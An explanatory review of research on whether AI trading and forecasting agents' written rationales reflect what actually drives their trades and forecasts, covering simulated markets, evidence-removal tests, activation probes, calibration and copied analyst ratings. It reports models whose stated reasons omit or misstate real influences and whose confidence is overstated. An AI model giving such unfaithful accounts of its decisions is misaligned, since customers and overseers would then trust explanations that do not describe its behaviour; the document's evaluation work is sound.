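Unlike a live market, a simulated one can be run many times, and researchers can set the true value of what the agents trade. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, the finance researchers Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui simulated markets using 14 models. Each market had either 20 agents running the same model or 24 agents split between two models. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares. After three practice rounds, it traded for 20 rounds in an auction that matched buyers and sellers at a single price.

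Cash earned 5 percent interest per round. A share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. The share's fundamental value was therefore:

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

The average dividend on a share equaled the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share was worth 14. The agents' instructions stated this value, and the experimenters bought back all shares at that price at the end. Paying much more than 14 made sense only for an agent that expected to resell at a higher price.

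Some models kept prices close to 14 and others produced large bubbles. The average squared gap between price and value was 0.05 in markets run on Llama 3.3 70B but 113.83 on the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, where prices were typically off by nearly 11 units. All 14 models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and given how much these two neighbouring releases differed, today's models may not behave like either.

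In each round, agents forecast prices, placed orders and updated two private files, one for plans and one for "insights", or lessons from earlier rounds. Ouyang and Sui scored each text +1 if it had more words about buying than about selling, −1 if it had fewer, and 0 otherwise. They tested whether the score predicted that the agent would be a net buyer in the next round, using 68,739 observations.

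The agents' written plans and insights helped predict their trades. Each one-point increase in the score went with a 20.5 percentage point higher chance of net buying for plans, and 16.7 points for insights. An agent was thus about 41 points more likely to be a net buyer after writing a buying plan than after writing a selling plan. Ouyang and Sui went further and called the text "a primary, causal driver" of trading.

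The same data suggest that the agents' purchase prices, and not just their stated expectations, affected their sales. When the price was above an agent's average purchase price, the agent was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be a net seller, and still 3.3 points more likely after controlling for its own price forecasts. Economists call this tendency to sell winners and keep losers the disposition effect. If the purchase price drives sales, a rationale that cites only the share's outlook is incomplete.

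Ouyang and Sui did not check whether agents mentioned their gains when they sold, so the agents' stated reasons may not have omitted the purchase price. They also set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14. For an agent that had bought no more, a "gain" meant only that the market price was above 14, which is a sound reason to sell regardless of what the agent paid. Changing the purchase price while keeping the market price fixed would show whether the purchase price itself affects sales.

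Ouyang and Sui also had a DeepSeek model score the agents' texts for 20 patterns of reasoning. During bubbles, the texts scored higher for chasing trends and for planning to resell an overpriced share to someone else. Ouyang and Sui concluded that agents often join bubbles knowingly. However, they also gave the scoring model the share's recent returns and its price relative to its value. The model could therefore have scored an ambiguous plan as speculative because those numbers indicated a bubble. Scoring the texts without the numbers would rule this out.

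### Whether the plan moves the order

A plan can predict an order without influencing it. Agents in this market could not borrow money, so an agent with no cash left could not buy. It would sensibly plan to sell, and any trade it made in the next round would be a sale. The lack of cash explains both the plan and the sale, so deleting the plan would change nothing. A high price could likewise prompt a plan to sell and, if it lasted, the sale itself.

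To account for some shared causes, Ouyang and Sui adjusted for lasting differences between agents, rounds and markets. The figure for plans fell only from 20.5 to 20.2 points, so the link is unlikely to reflect merely, for instance, a habit of buying in early rounds. But these adjustments don't cover an agent's cash and shares at the time, or the price it faced in that round. The same adjustments weakened the link between plans and forecasts for the next round much more. Its coefficient fell from 0.404 to 0.103, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this data.

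Ouyang and Sui describe the plans as coming before the trades, but the response format in their appendix puts the orders first and the plan near the end, so the plan is written too late to affect the orders in the same response. It can affect the orders in the next response, because the experimenters copied each plan into the agent's next prompt. Claude's exit plan in Alpha Arena could have influenced its later decisions in the same way.

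Written instructions can change trading. In another experiment, Ouyang and Sui added instructions to every agent's prompt. Their market-level measure was 16.96 without added instructions, 22.28 when the instructions encouraged agents to chase price trends, and 15.44 when the instructions discouraged it. Encouragement had a statistically clear effect for only five of the 20 patterns they tried. The researchers also wrote these instructions themselves, and a model may treat them differently from its own notes.

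Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, found a similarly mixed response to text stored in an agent's memory. They simulated 32 agents trading five US stocks through 2024, and repeated this with four models. Each agent traded in one of two styles, based either on price patterns or on company accounts, and decided every ten trading days whether to switch. The researchers gave agents every combination of four character traits:

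- loss aversion, or sticking with a style after poor results;
- herding, or joining the style that most agents use;
- sensitivity to wealth, or switching when the other style would have earned more;
- sensitivity to mispricing, or moving towards company accounts when prices stray from value.

Half the agents had each trait. The table shows the chance that a random agent with the trait displayed the matching behaviour more strongly than a random agent without it. A figure of 0.50 means the trait made no difference. The last column shows results for simple traders that the researchers programmed to follow the traits.

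| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen2.5-72B | Programmed traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Herding | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity to wealth | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Only loss aversion clearly affected all four models. The two figures of 0.68 narrowly passed the usual test of significance, but with 16 comparisons, about one should pass by chance. The programmed traders scored well on all four traits, so the measures can detect the behaviour when it is present. These models are also old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions more closely.

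Because Li and colleagues assigned the traits themselves, their comparison is better evidence of cause than a correlation between plans and orders. It shows that a sentence can remain in an agent's memory all year without visibly affecting its trades. Each agent also explained every decision to switch or stay, but the researchers statistically tested only the behaviour. An agent with the herding trait might well have written that it was joining the majority, even if it would have switched without the trait.

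The missing experiment would do for an agent's own plans what Li and colleagues did for traits. A tester would take a recorded round from the simulated market and keep the prices, cash, shares and insights exactly as they were. The tester would run the agent many times with a plan to buy, and many times with a plan to sell of similar length and detail. Both plans must be possible, since an agent with no shares would have to ignore a plan to sell them. Then:

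influence of the plan = (buy rate with the buying plan) − (buy rate with the selling plan)

Suppose the agent buys in 80 percent of runs with the buying plan and 75 percent with the selling plan. The plan's influence is then 0.05, and the plan mostly reflected conditions that would have led to a purchase anyway. If the agent buys in only 30 percent of runs with the selling plan, the influence is 0.50, and the plan helped cause the order. Runs with no plan would show whether the buying plan encouraged purchases, the selling plan discouraged them, or both.

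Nof1 could run the same test on Claude's bitcoin trade. At the last review before the position closed, the four-hour RSI was 58.7, well above the plan's threshold of 40 for abandoning the trade. Nof1 could replay that review with the threshold changed to 60. If Claude then closed the position, the written plan was controlling its decision, but if it still held, something else was. Outsiders can't repeat the review exactly because Nof1 did not publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that all six models received.

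A plan can drive an order and still misstate why the agent traded. In the earlier worked example, an analyst's rating led an agent to buy, but its rationale cited earnings. Suppose the rating led the agent to write a plan to buy "because earnings are strong", and the plan then led to the purchase. Swapping the plan would change the order, so the plan would pass the test, but the agent's stated reasons would still omit the rating. To detect the rating's influence, the tester would have to remove the rating before the agent wrote its plan.

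## What happens to a forecaster's reasoning when its evidence is changed

It is easier to test the effect of removing one piece of evidence on a forecaster, a model that reads news and predicts an event, than on an agent running a live account. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed individual news articles and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning each changed. They studied forecasts rather than trades, but many trades depend on a forecast.

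Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained from an open model with 8 billion parameters to forecast better. The model typically read a question and a few news articles, reasoned, answered in a few words, and gave the probability that its answer was right. One question was which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. According to *Curating the Future*, one model read 250,000 news articles and wrote questions about later events, and a second filtered out the poor ones, leaving about 52,000.

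The model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 percent when none did. Part of that gap may exist because heavily covered events are easier to predict. Comparing the model's answers to the same question before and after removing articles avoids this problem.

### Removing one article at a time

For each of 354 questions, Sarfati's team ran the model with all the articles and then without each one in turn. This gave 1,303 pairs of prompts. They collected three responses to each prompt and averaged the stated probabilities. The movement in the forecast was the difference between each pair's two averages.

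A change in reasoning is harder to measure, because the model words its reasoning differently every time. The researchers therefore compared the three original texts with one another, and then with the texts the model wrote after the removal:

change in reasoning = (similarity among the original texts) − (similarity between the original and new texts)

Similarity is the average of two scores, one for shared words and one for matching sequences of characters. If the original texts score 0.50 against each other and 0.42 against those written without the article, the change is 0.08. If they score 0.50 in both comparisons, removing the article changed the wording no more than a rerun would.

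The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of the 1,303 pairs. In 107 of these 460, or 23 percent, the reasoning showed no change beyond noise. Across all 1,303 pairs, the rank correlation between the size of the change in the forecast and the size of the change in the reasoning was only 0.215. It would be 1 if larger forecast changes always came with larger reasoning changes, and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

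This is weaker evidence of omitted drivers than it seems. Suppose a 400-word chain of thought relies on an article and names it in one sentence. Without the article, that sentence disappears but the rest may stay much the same, so the change may not exceed the noise. The pair would then count as silent even though the original reasoning named the driver. The wording can also change a lot when neither text names the article. The researchers recorded whether each text cited the removed article, which is a more direct test, but they did not report the results.

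Many of the 460 movements could also be noise. With three responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s

where s is the standard deviation of the stated probability when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If s were 0.066 and the noise followed a bell curve, 35 percent of pairs would move by more than 0.05 even if no article had any influence. The observed share, 460 of 1,303, is also 35 percent.

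The true value of s may be smaller, and some articles surely did affect the forecasts. But Sarfati and colleagues did not report testing whether the movements exceeded ordinary sampling variation, and noise on this scale is plausible. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a different small forecaster twice on unchanged inputs. Its forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples. If s is 0.066, about 14 responses per prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.025, half the cutoff.

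Noise may also hide real changes in the reasoning. Only 23 percent of the 460 pairs showed no change beyond noise, compared with the roughly half expected if removing an article had no effect on the text. The reasoning therefore usually changed when the forecast did. Noise in two measures tends to weaken the correlation between them, so 0.215 may understate the true correlation.

The forecast measure misses changes in the model's answer because it uses only the stated probability. If the model switches from one court to another but still states 0.6, the measured movement is zero.

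### Adding a misleading article

In a second experiment, the researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the evidence for each of 489 questions. A Claude model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and whether it accepted the article. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2 percent of questions. On another 14.7 percent, it cited the article but resisted it. It adopted the article without citing it on only 12 questions, or 2.5 percent.

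The two experiments count different things, so they don't show that the model is roughly ten times more open about added articles than about removed ones.

| | Removing a real article | Adding a misleading article |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cases | 107 | 12 |
| Out of | 460 pairs in which the forecast moved by more than 0.05 | 409 questions on which the model adopted the article |
| What counts as silence | The wording changed no more than in a rerun | None of the three responses cited the article |
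| Silent rate | 23 percent | 2.9 percent |

The second standard is also generous, because a question counts as open if any one of three responses cites the article. Of the individual responses that adopted the article, 3.8 percent did not mention it. That figure is more relevant to a customer who sees one rationale per trade.

The articles also differed. A real article may repeat what others say, whereas a model wrote the misleading one to change the answer. A forecaster has an obvious reason to cite the misleading article if it believes it. The forecasters that Lu and Zhang misled with fabricated news also cited it openly. As with the hints described earlier, a trading agent might cite a respectable influence such as a takeover rumour but leave out the price it paid for the shares.

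The comparison would be fairer if the same judge read the original reasoning from the removal experiment and checked whether it cited each article that later proved influential.

### Answers given without reasoning

Sarfati's team also tested how much the reasoning contributed to the forecast. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once. For each question, they collected ten answers this way and ten with normal reasoning.

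On 67 percent of the main test questions, the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. Its confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

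The 67 percent may understate how often the answer was settled in advance. The smaller model often gave different answers to the same question, so the most common answer might differ even between two batches of ten reasoned answers. It's unclear how often that would happen, and so how many of the mismatches came from the reasoning. The match was lower, at 56 percent, on a set of questions that came with little or no news.

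These results agree with the earlier experiments in which probes predicted small models' answers before their reasoning began. The reasoning may still be faithful, because the model reads the articles before it gives an immediate answer, and its later reasoning can cite the article that determined that answer. But the model usually doesn't reach its answer by weighing the evidence step by step.

The removal test could use the model's immediate answers. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each candidate answer, with no sampling noise and at most a fiftieth of the usual compute. A tester could compare these probabilities with and without an article. This would measure the article's influence only on the immediate answer, so the tester would still need full reruns for questions on which reasoning changes the result.

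Sarfati and colleagues built a simple filter that reduces computing by letting the model skip reasoning when its immediate answer already looks settled. The filter cut the text the model generated by 30 to 47 percent, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. If a trading firm adopted such a filter, its agent would make many decisions without a chain of thought and would have to write any rationale for them afterwards.

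### What the probes read

The researchers also trained probes to estimate from the smaller model's activations whether its answer was right. They ran the model on past questions and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. Each probe took the activations from one layer, combined them across the prompt and the reasoning, and converted the result into a probability p that the answer was right. Training changed only the probe, not the forecaster, and aimed to reduce this penalty:

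penalty = −log p if the answer was right, or −log(1 − p) if it was wrong

A probe that outputs 0.9 is penalized 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. It therefore learns which patterns of activation tend to accompany right answers. Its training includes no information about which article influenced the forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector" for unfaithful reasoning. They compared its output before and after each change of evidence, combining the 1,303 removals with the 489 insertions. The rank correlation between shifts in the probe's output and shifts in the forecast was 0.565. The probe correctly indicated the direction of the forecast's shift in 83.6 percent of all cases and in 78.5 percent of the 107 silent removals.

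That name is misleading, because the probe's output is a single number for the chance that the answer is right. Suppose removing either a court listing or a journalist's guess would lower that number from 0.7 to 0.6. A tester couldn't tell from the number alone which of the two the model relied on. The tester would have to remove each one separately, and the change in the forecast would then show which one mattered without the probe. For a single forecast with nothing to compare it to, the probe estimates confidence but doesn't show whether the reasoning omitted something.

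It's also unsurprising that the probe and the forecast move together, because both estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the model reasons more optimistically on one run, both may rise even if the missing article had no influence. The 0.565 isn't directly comparable with the 0.215 for written reasoning either, because it includes insertions and the 0.215 covers only removals. The insertions probably moved forecasts further, and a wider range of movements tends to raise a correlation.

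The probe shifted by an average of 0.065 in silent cases, compared with 0.088 in other cases where the forecast moved by almost the same amount. The researchers infer that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. But the silent group may contain more cases where the stated probability moved only by chance.

A probe that identified which evidence influenced a forecast would need different training. Researchers could remove each article in turn, measure how much the forecast changes, and train a probe to predict that change from the activations in the original run. If the probe worked on new questions, it could flag an influential article that the reasoning did not mention.

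The removal and insertion results come from one small model that Eternis trained specifically to forecast. In the experiments described earlier, some models disclosed hints much more often than others, so the silent rates here may not apply to the larger general-purpose models that many trading agents use.

### Ratings of how well the reasoning fits the forecast

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the reasoning of larger models but did not change their evidence. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices, and returns probabilities with a short rationale.

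For a sample of 100 events, the researchers asked the models for fuller reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how well it led to the final probabilities. To earn a 5 on that quality, the reasoning had to let a reader derive every probability from the stated evidence and weights. It could still earn a 3 if some probabilities seemed arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 3.97 at its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.92, Claude Sonnet 4 3.39, and Llama 4 Maverick 2.14. People also rated 170 of the forecasts without seeing Claude's scores, and their ratings on this quality differed from Claude's by 0.37 points on average.

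These ratings measure whether a rationale is consistent with the forecast, not whether it is faithful to how the model produced it. A model could take 70 percent from the market price, then write a rationale with weights for injuries and recent form that add up to 70. That rationale would deserve a high rating, and human raters would probably agree with the judge because they read the same text.

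In one example from Yang and colleagues, the market gave Real Madrid about a 74 percent chance of beating Al Hilal in a football match. GPT-4o lowered this to 70 percent, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79 percent, on the grounds that Al Hilal's missing top scorer and weaker team outweighed those problems. Each rationale is consistent with the forecast, but can't establish that the news caused the adjustment. A tester could remove the news about Madrid's line-up, keep the market price fixed, and check whether GPT-4o still forecast 70 percent.

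Low ratings may be more informative than high ones. If a probability doesn't follow from the stated reasons, something else may have set it, or the model's explanation may be poor. A tester with a limited budget could start with the low-rated forecasts.

Asking for fuller reasoning also made little difference to forecast quality. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The score changed by less than 0.02 for every model they tested. The researchers suggest that the request mainly produced a structured summary, which fits the small benefit the Eternis model got from reasoning. Individual forecasts may still have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average.

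### Confidence as part of the account

An agent's stated confidence is part of its account of a decision. Customers can use it to judge how far to rely on the forecast. It can also determine how much money is at stake, as in Alpha Arena, where the prompt tied bet size to the model's confidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. The models saw no news or market prices. They reasoned, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence that the answer was yes from 0 to 100. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and how often the event happened.

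| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it gave a number below 50 | Calibration error | Wrong when over 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 27.7% |

All five models were overconfident. When they were more than 90 percent confident, they should have been wrong less than 10 percent of the time, but were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time.

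The first two columns suggest that GPT-5.2 may have had the largest calibration error because it reported the wrong number. Nel instead attributed the error to the model's long reasoning and concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. A model that answers no should give a number below 50, but GPT-5.2 did so only once in 231 such answers. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of yes, so the scoring treated "no, 95" as a 95 percent chance of yes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions most closely and had the smallest calibration error. The error rates in the last column are more reliable because they compare each yes-or-no answer with the outcome.

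A trading customer could make the same mistake, because "Sell, confidence 90" might mean a 90 percent chance that the price will fall, that the trade will make money, or that the analysis is sound. The developer needs to define the number before anyone can check whether it is accurate.

Calibration looked much better in Prophet Arena, where leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had errors of about 0.04. But those models answered different questions, and they saw market prices, so some of their calibration may have come from the market.

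The Eternis model was overconfident even though its prompt said it would be scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70 percent of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right only 44 percent of the time. The best-calibrated probe had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues attribute overconfidence more to how a model reports its confidence than to a lack of self-knowledge.

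For this model, the evidence for that claim is thin. The probe and the stated confidence were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, each with an AUC of about 0.76. The probe's advantage was that its scale was more accurate, and anyone with enough past forecasts could correct the stated confidence directly by reading 0.93 as 0.70. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model whose activations held information about accuracy that its stated confidence lacked. A probe had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated confidence.

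An overconfident agent can still give a faithful rationale. For example, it can be far too sure that a share will rise but correctly name the news that led it to buy.

Stated confidence should also respond to the evidence a rationale cites. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and later news items, and asked small models for their confidence with and without the news. The models' confidence often moved in the same direction as that of human forecasters on the website Metaculus, but not far enough. Part of the shortfall may come from the models' 1-to-10 scale, which can't express a rise from 60 to 65 percent.

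Yuan and colleagues did not examine the models' written reasons. A model that called the news decisive but barely changed its confidence would be overstating the news's influence, which is the opposite fault to leaving out something that did influence its forecast.

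## Influences on trades that rationales leave out

Researchers have often shown that an input changed a trading model's decision without checking whether the model's rationale mentioned it. Ouyang and Sui, for example, showed this way that the purchase price influenced sales in their simulated market. Research on the influence of analysts' opinions, preferences learned in training, and models' memories of what the market did next has the same gap.

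### Copied opinions

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) ran a test similar to the earlier worked example, but with real analyst reports instead of an invented rating. They collected 8,868 reports on companies, each opening with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked 19 models to analyze the reports and give their own rating with a reason. The models saw the reports in three versions: as written, without the opening sentence, and with a false rating in place of the real one.

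Showing models the analyst's real rating raised their agreement with the analyst by 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect is limited because the rest of the report usually supports the same rating. Even without seeing the rating, most models agreed with the analyst more than three-quarters of the time.

False ratings are a harder test because they may contradict the report. On average, the 19 models gave the false rating in about 38 percent of cases, although Hu and Zhao report about 30 percent in their text. The models would have given some of these ratings without seeing them. With no rating shown, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the analyst on 10.5 percent of reports. The false rating always differed from the analyst's, so GPT-4.1 would have given it without seeing it on at most 10.5 percent of reports. When shown the false rating, GPT-4.1 gave it on 48.8 percent of reports,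 so seeing it changed the model's answer on at least 38 percent of reports. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other models.

| Model | Disagreed with the analyst when shown no rating | Gave the false rating when shown it | Minimum influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 60.4% | 39 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.5% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.5% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| Gemma 7B | 12.4% | 11.5% | None shown |

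Real ratings raised Gemma 7B's agreement with analysts by 10 points, but the model rarely followed false ones. It may use ratings to settle close calls and ignore those that contradict the report.

Every answer came with a reason, but Hu and Zhao did not check whether the reasons mentioned the rating. They printed one pair of answers, in which a Llama 3 model rated Bank of America bullish when given the analyst's buy rating and neutral without it. The bullish answer mostly cited the bank's long-term strength and low share price, but a note at the end said the rating was bullish "because the analyst believes" in that strength. The model thus at least partly disclosed that it was following the analyst. The experiment shows that ratings influence models, but it does not show that models leave the ratings out of their reasons.

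Copying the analysts did not make the models' forecasts more accurate. Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with each stock's performance over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for market movements. Each year they labelled the top 30 percent of results bullish, the bottom 30 percent bearish and the rest neutral. The analysts were right 33 percent of the time, whereas always answering neutral would have scored 40 percent.

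Hu and Zhao also trained three small models to rely less on analysts, using pairs of answers and rewarding each model for preferring one of the two. To write the preferred answers, they gave a model the rating that later proved right and told it to construct reasoning that led to it. Accuracy improved, reaching 38 percent for Qwen3-8B. But every preferred answer was a post-hoc rationalization, so this training could reduce copying while teaching models to justify answers they already have.

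Models don't always follow other people's opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that language-model agents in Federal Reserve experiments followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information.

### Built-in preferences

Training can also give a model preferences. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple stock.

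Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for such preferences by giving models evenly balanced evidence. For each of 427 large US companies, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent four arguments for buying and four for selling, each predicting a 5 percent price move. Six other models read equal numbers of arguments for each side, such as two and two, and had to choose between buying and selling. The researchers repeated this ten times per stock, shuffling the arguments, and calculated:

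preference score = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

The score measures how one-sided a model's choices are, regardless of which side it favors. Nine buys and one sell give a score of 0.8, as do one buy and nine sells. A model that chose at random would still average about 0.25.

Lee and colleagues found no sector that models favoured in general, although the survey cites their study as evidence that most models prefer technology stocks. Technology scored highest for only one model, DeepSeek-V3, while energy scored highest for three. The researchers did conclude that most models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest. But a model that firmly recommended selling shares in large companies would produce the same pattern.

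The evidence for contrarian bets, which go against the recent price trend, is better because the researchers measured their direction. They paired an argument for following the trend with one for betting against it, and each type supported buying as often as selling. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. For GPT-4.1, the difference was 40 percentage points.

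These leanings were also hard to overturn. When the researchers made the arguments against a model's preferred side predict a 15 percent move and left those in favour at 5 percent, most models still changed sides less than 60 percent of the time.

The models had to give a reason for each choice, but Lee and colleagues did not analyze the reasons and printed only two. In one, a model said it bought Diamondback Energy because two 5 percent gains "outweigh" two 5 percent losses, although they cancel out. In the other, a model bought Halliburton and called the outlook "net positive", although it had one argument for a 5 percent gain and two for 5 percent losses.

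Neither stated reason explains what decided the trade. It may have been a preference for the company, or one of the invented arguments may have been more persuasive. Replacing the company's name with a placeholder would help distinguish these explanations. The study shows a contrarian leaning in several models, but two examples can't establish how often their stated reasons omit it.

### Remembered outcomes

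Developers usually test trading agents on past markets, and a model may have learned during training how those markets turned out. If the training data showed that a company's shares doubled, an agent could buy them for that reason but cite strong earnings. Its returns would then look like skill, and its rationale would seem to explain them.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes two tests for this kind of hindsight. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent after the models' training cutoff. The drop is consistent with memory having inflated the earlier results, but a less favourable market could also have contributed. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests for hindsight more directly by giving models monthly economic data with the date shown, hidden or shifted. All six models from 2026 showed hindsight triggered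 by the date.

As the survey describes them, these studies measured returns and decisions, but not whether the models' stated reasons mentioned what they remembered. A memory does sometimes show up in the text, as in another study the survey covers, where a model reading earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. A reader would notice that immediately, but wouldn't notice if a remembered price rise lay behind an ordinary sentence about earnings.

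*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons agents gave for their trades. Its benchmark, KTD-FIN, has agents trade 300 large Chinese stocks using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The researchers can replace company names with labels such as "asset_0006", dates with day numbers, or both, without changing the market data. When ten models tried to identify the disguised companies, none got more than 3 percent right on the first guess.

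When the model Step-3.5-Flash could see real names and dates, it justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power as a defensive utility. Neither description was in the market data, so both came from the model's training. When names and dates were hidden, it justified its trades only by returns, rankings, volatility and losses.

Company names alone can also cause trades. When Zhu and colleagues withheld all market data, Step-3.5-Flash traded if it could see the names and held cash if it couldn't. The median return was −0.16 percent, so the model was probably acting on companies' reputations rather than a memory of which shares went up. Its stated reasons mentioned those reputations, so this result isn't evidence that rationales leave out influences on trades.

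When the researchers hid only the names, the stated reasons had a different fault. The model said it bought one anonymous stock partly because "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no information about the company's business. Unless it had guessed which company this was, it could not have weighed those fundamentals, so they almost certainly did not drive the trade. In other reasons from this group, the model called a stock's valuation "elevated" or "reasonable", but it may just have meant that the price was high or low compared with recent weeks.

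This comparison rests on 14 printed reasons from one model, for different stocks, and Zhu and colleagues did not count how often each kind of reason appeared. Some of the specific details may also have come from the data rather than the model's memory. The researchers treat a mention of a chipmaker's jump on October 18 as knowledge the data couldn't supply, but an agent that looked up daily prices with real dates could have seen the jump.

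Hiding names and dates also changed how three newer models traded. It cut the share of days on which Claude Opus 4.7 made no trades from 20 percent to 2 percent, and more than tripled its turnover. Each model's median return fell by about one percentage point. The researchers did not publish the models' reasons, so readers can't tell whether the models disclosed the influence of names or dates.

With names and dates hidden, Step-3.5-Flash repeatedly gave low volatility as a reason to buy. Yet the ten models that Zhu and colleagues tested on a longer period held, on average, stocks that were slightly more volatile than the market. They also strongly favoured stocks that tended to rise during the trading day. The average may not describe Step-3.5-Flash, which was one of the ten. But if an agent keeps citing low volatility, anyone with its trading record can check whether its holdings are less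 volatile than the stocks it passed over, without rerunning the agent.

### Connections between stocks

Rationales usually explain one stock at a time, but a portfolio's risk also depends on how its stocks move together. In Xue's experiment, described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about 51 US stocks. The two share classes of Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved almost in step, with a correlation of 0.994. GPT-5.5 twice proposed putting 160 percent of the portfolio into the two combined, citing each one's momentum. The risk controls cut this to less than 10 percent. GPT-5.5 made a similar proposal for Exxon and Chevron, and Gemini made one for Home Depot and Lowe's.

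Xue calls this a "correlation blind spot" and reports that the models rarely mentioned diversification, but gives no count. The size of the cuts is weak evidence for such a blind spot. The controls limited every stock to 8 percent of the portfolio, so they would have blocked such large positions even if the two stocks had been unrelated. The controls also made 2,040 cuts to a simple buy-and-hold portfolio, compared with 1,200 to Gemini's.

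If the models did ignore the correlation, it did not drive their trades, and a rationale that left it out was accurate. Adding a sentence about diversification would have made the rationale more reassuring but less faithful. The fault would lie in the trading decision, and the omission would be a useful clue to that fault.

A tester could check whether the correlation between two stocks affected a model's trades by altering the price histories so that the stocks no longer moved together but kept the same average return and volatility. If the model's requested positions changed, the correlation was influencing them, and a rationale that never mentioned it would be incomplete. Xue did not vary the correlations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they influenced the positions or whether the rationales left out that influence.

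### Comparing stated factors with SHAP values

Each experiment so far dealt with one or two influences. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a widely used method for dividing a prediction among all its inputs. It starts with a prediction that uses none of the inputs, adds them one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

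SHAP value of an input = average of (prediction just after adding it − prediction just before)

In the earlier worked example, the agent bought in 90 percent of runs with both the earnings paragraph and the rating, 30 percent without the rating, and 85 percent without the earnings paragraph. Suppose it buys in 20 percent of runs with neither. Adding the rating first raises the buy rate by 65 points, from 20 to 85, and adding it second raises it by 60, from 30 to 90. The rating's SHAP value is the average of the two, 62.5 points. The value for the earnings paragraph is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.5 points. The two values add up to the full 70-point rise, from 20 to 90.

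SHAP can detect influences that the forecasting experiments would miss by removing one input at a time. Suppose two articles report the same takeover and either would be enough to make the agent buy. Removing just one doesn't change the decision, so both seem irrelevant, whereas SHAP gives each article half the credit.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP values with models' own accounts of how factors matter. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. The models saw only a list of facts, such as financial ratios. In separate prompts, the researchers named one factor at a time and asked the models whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

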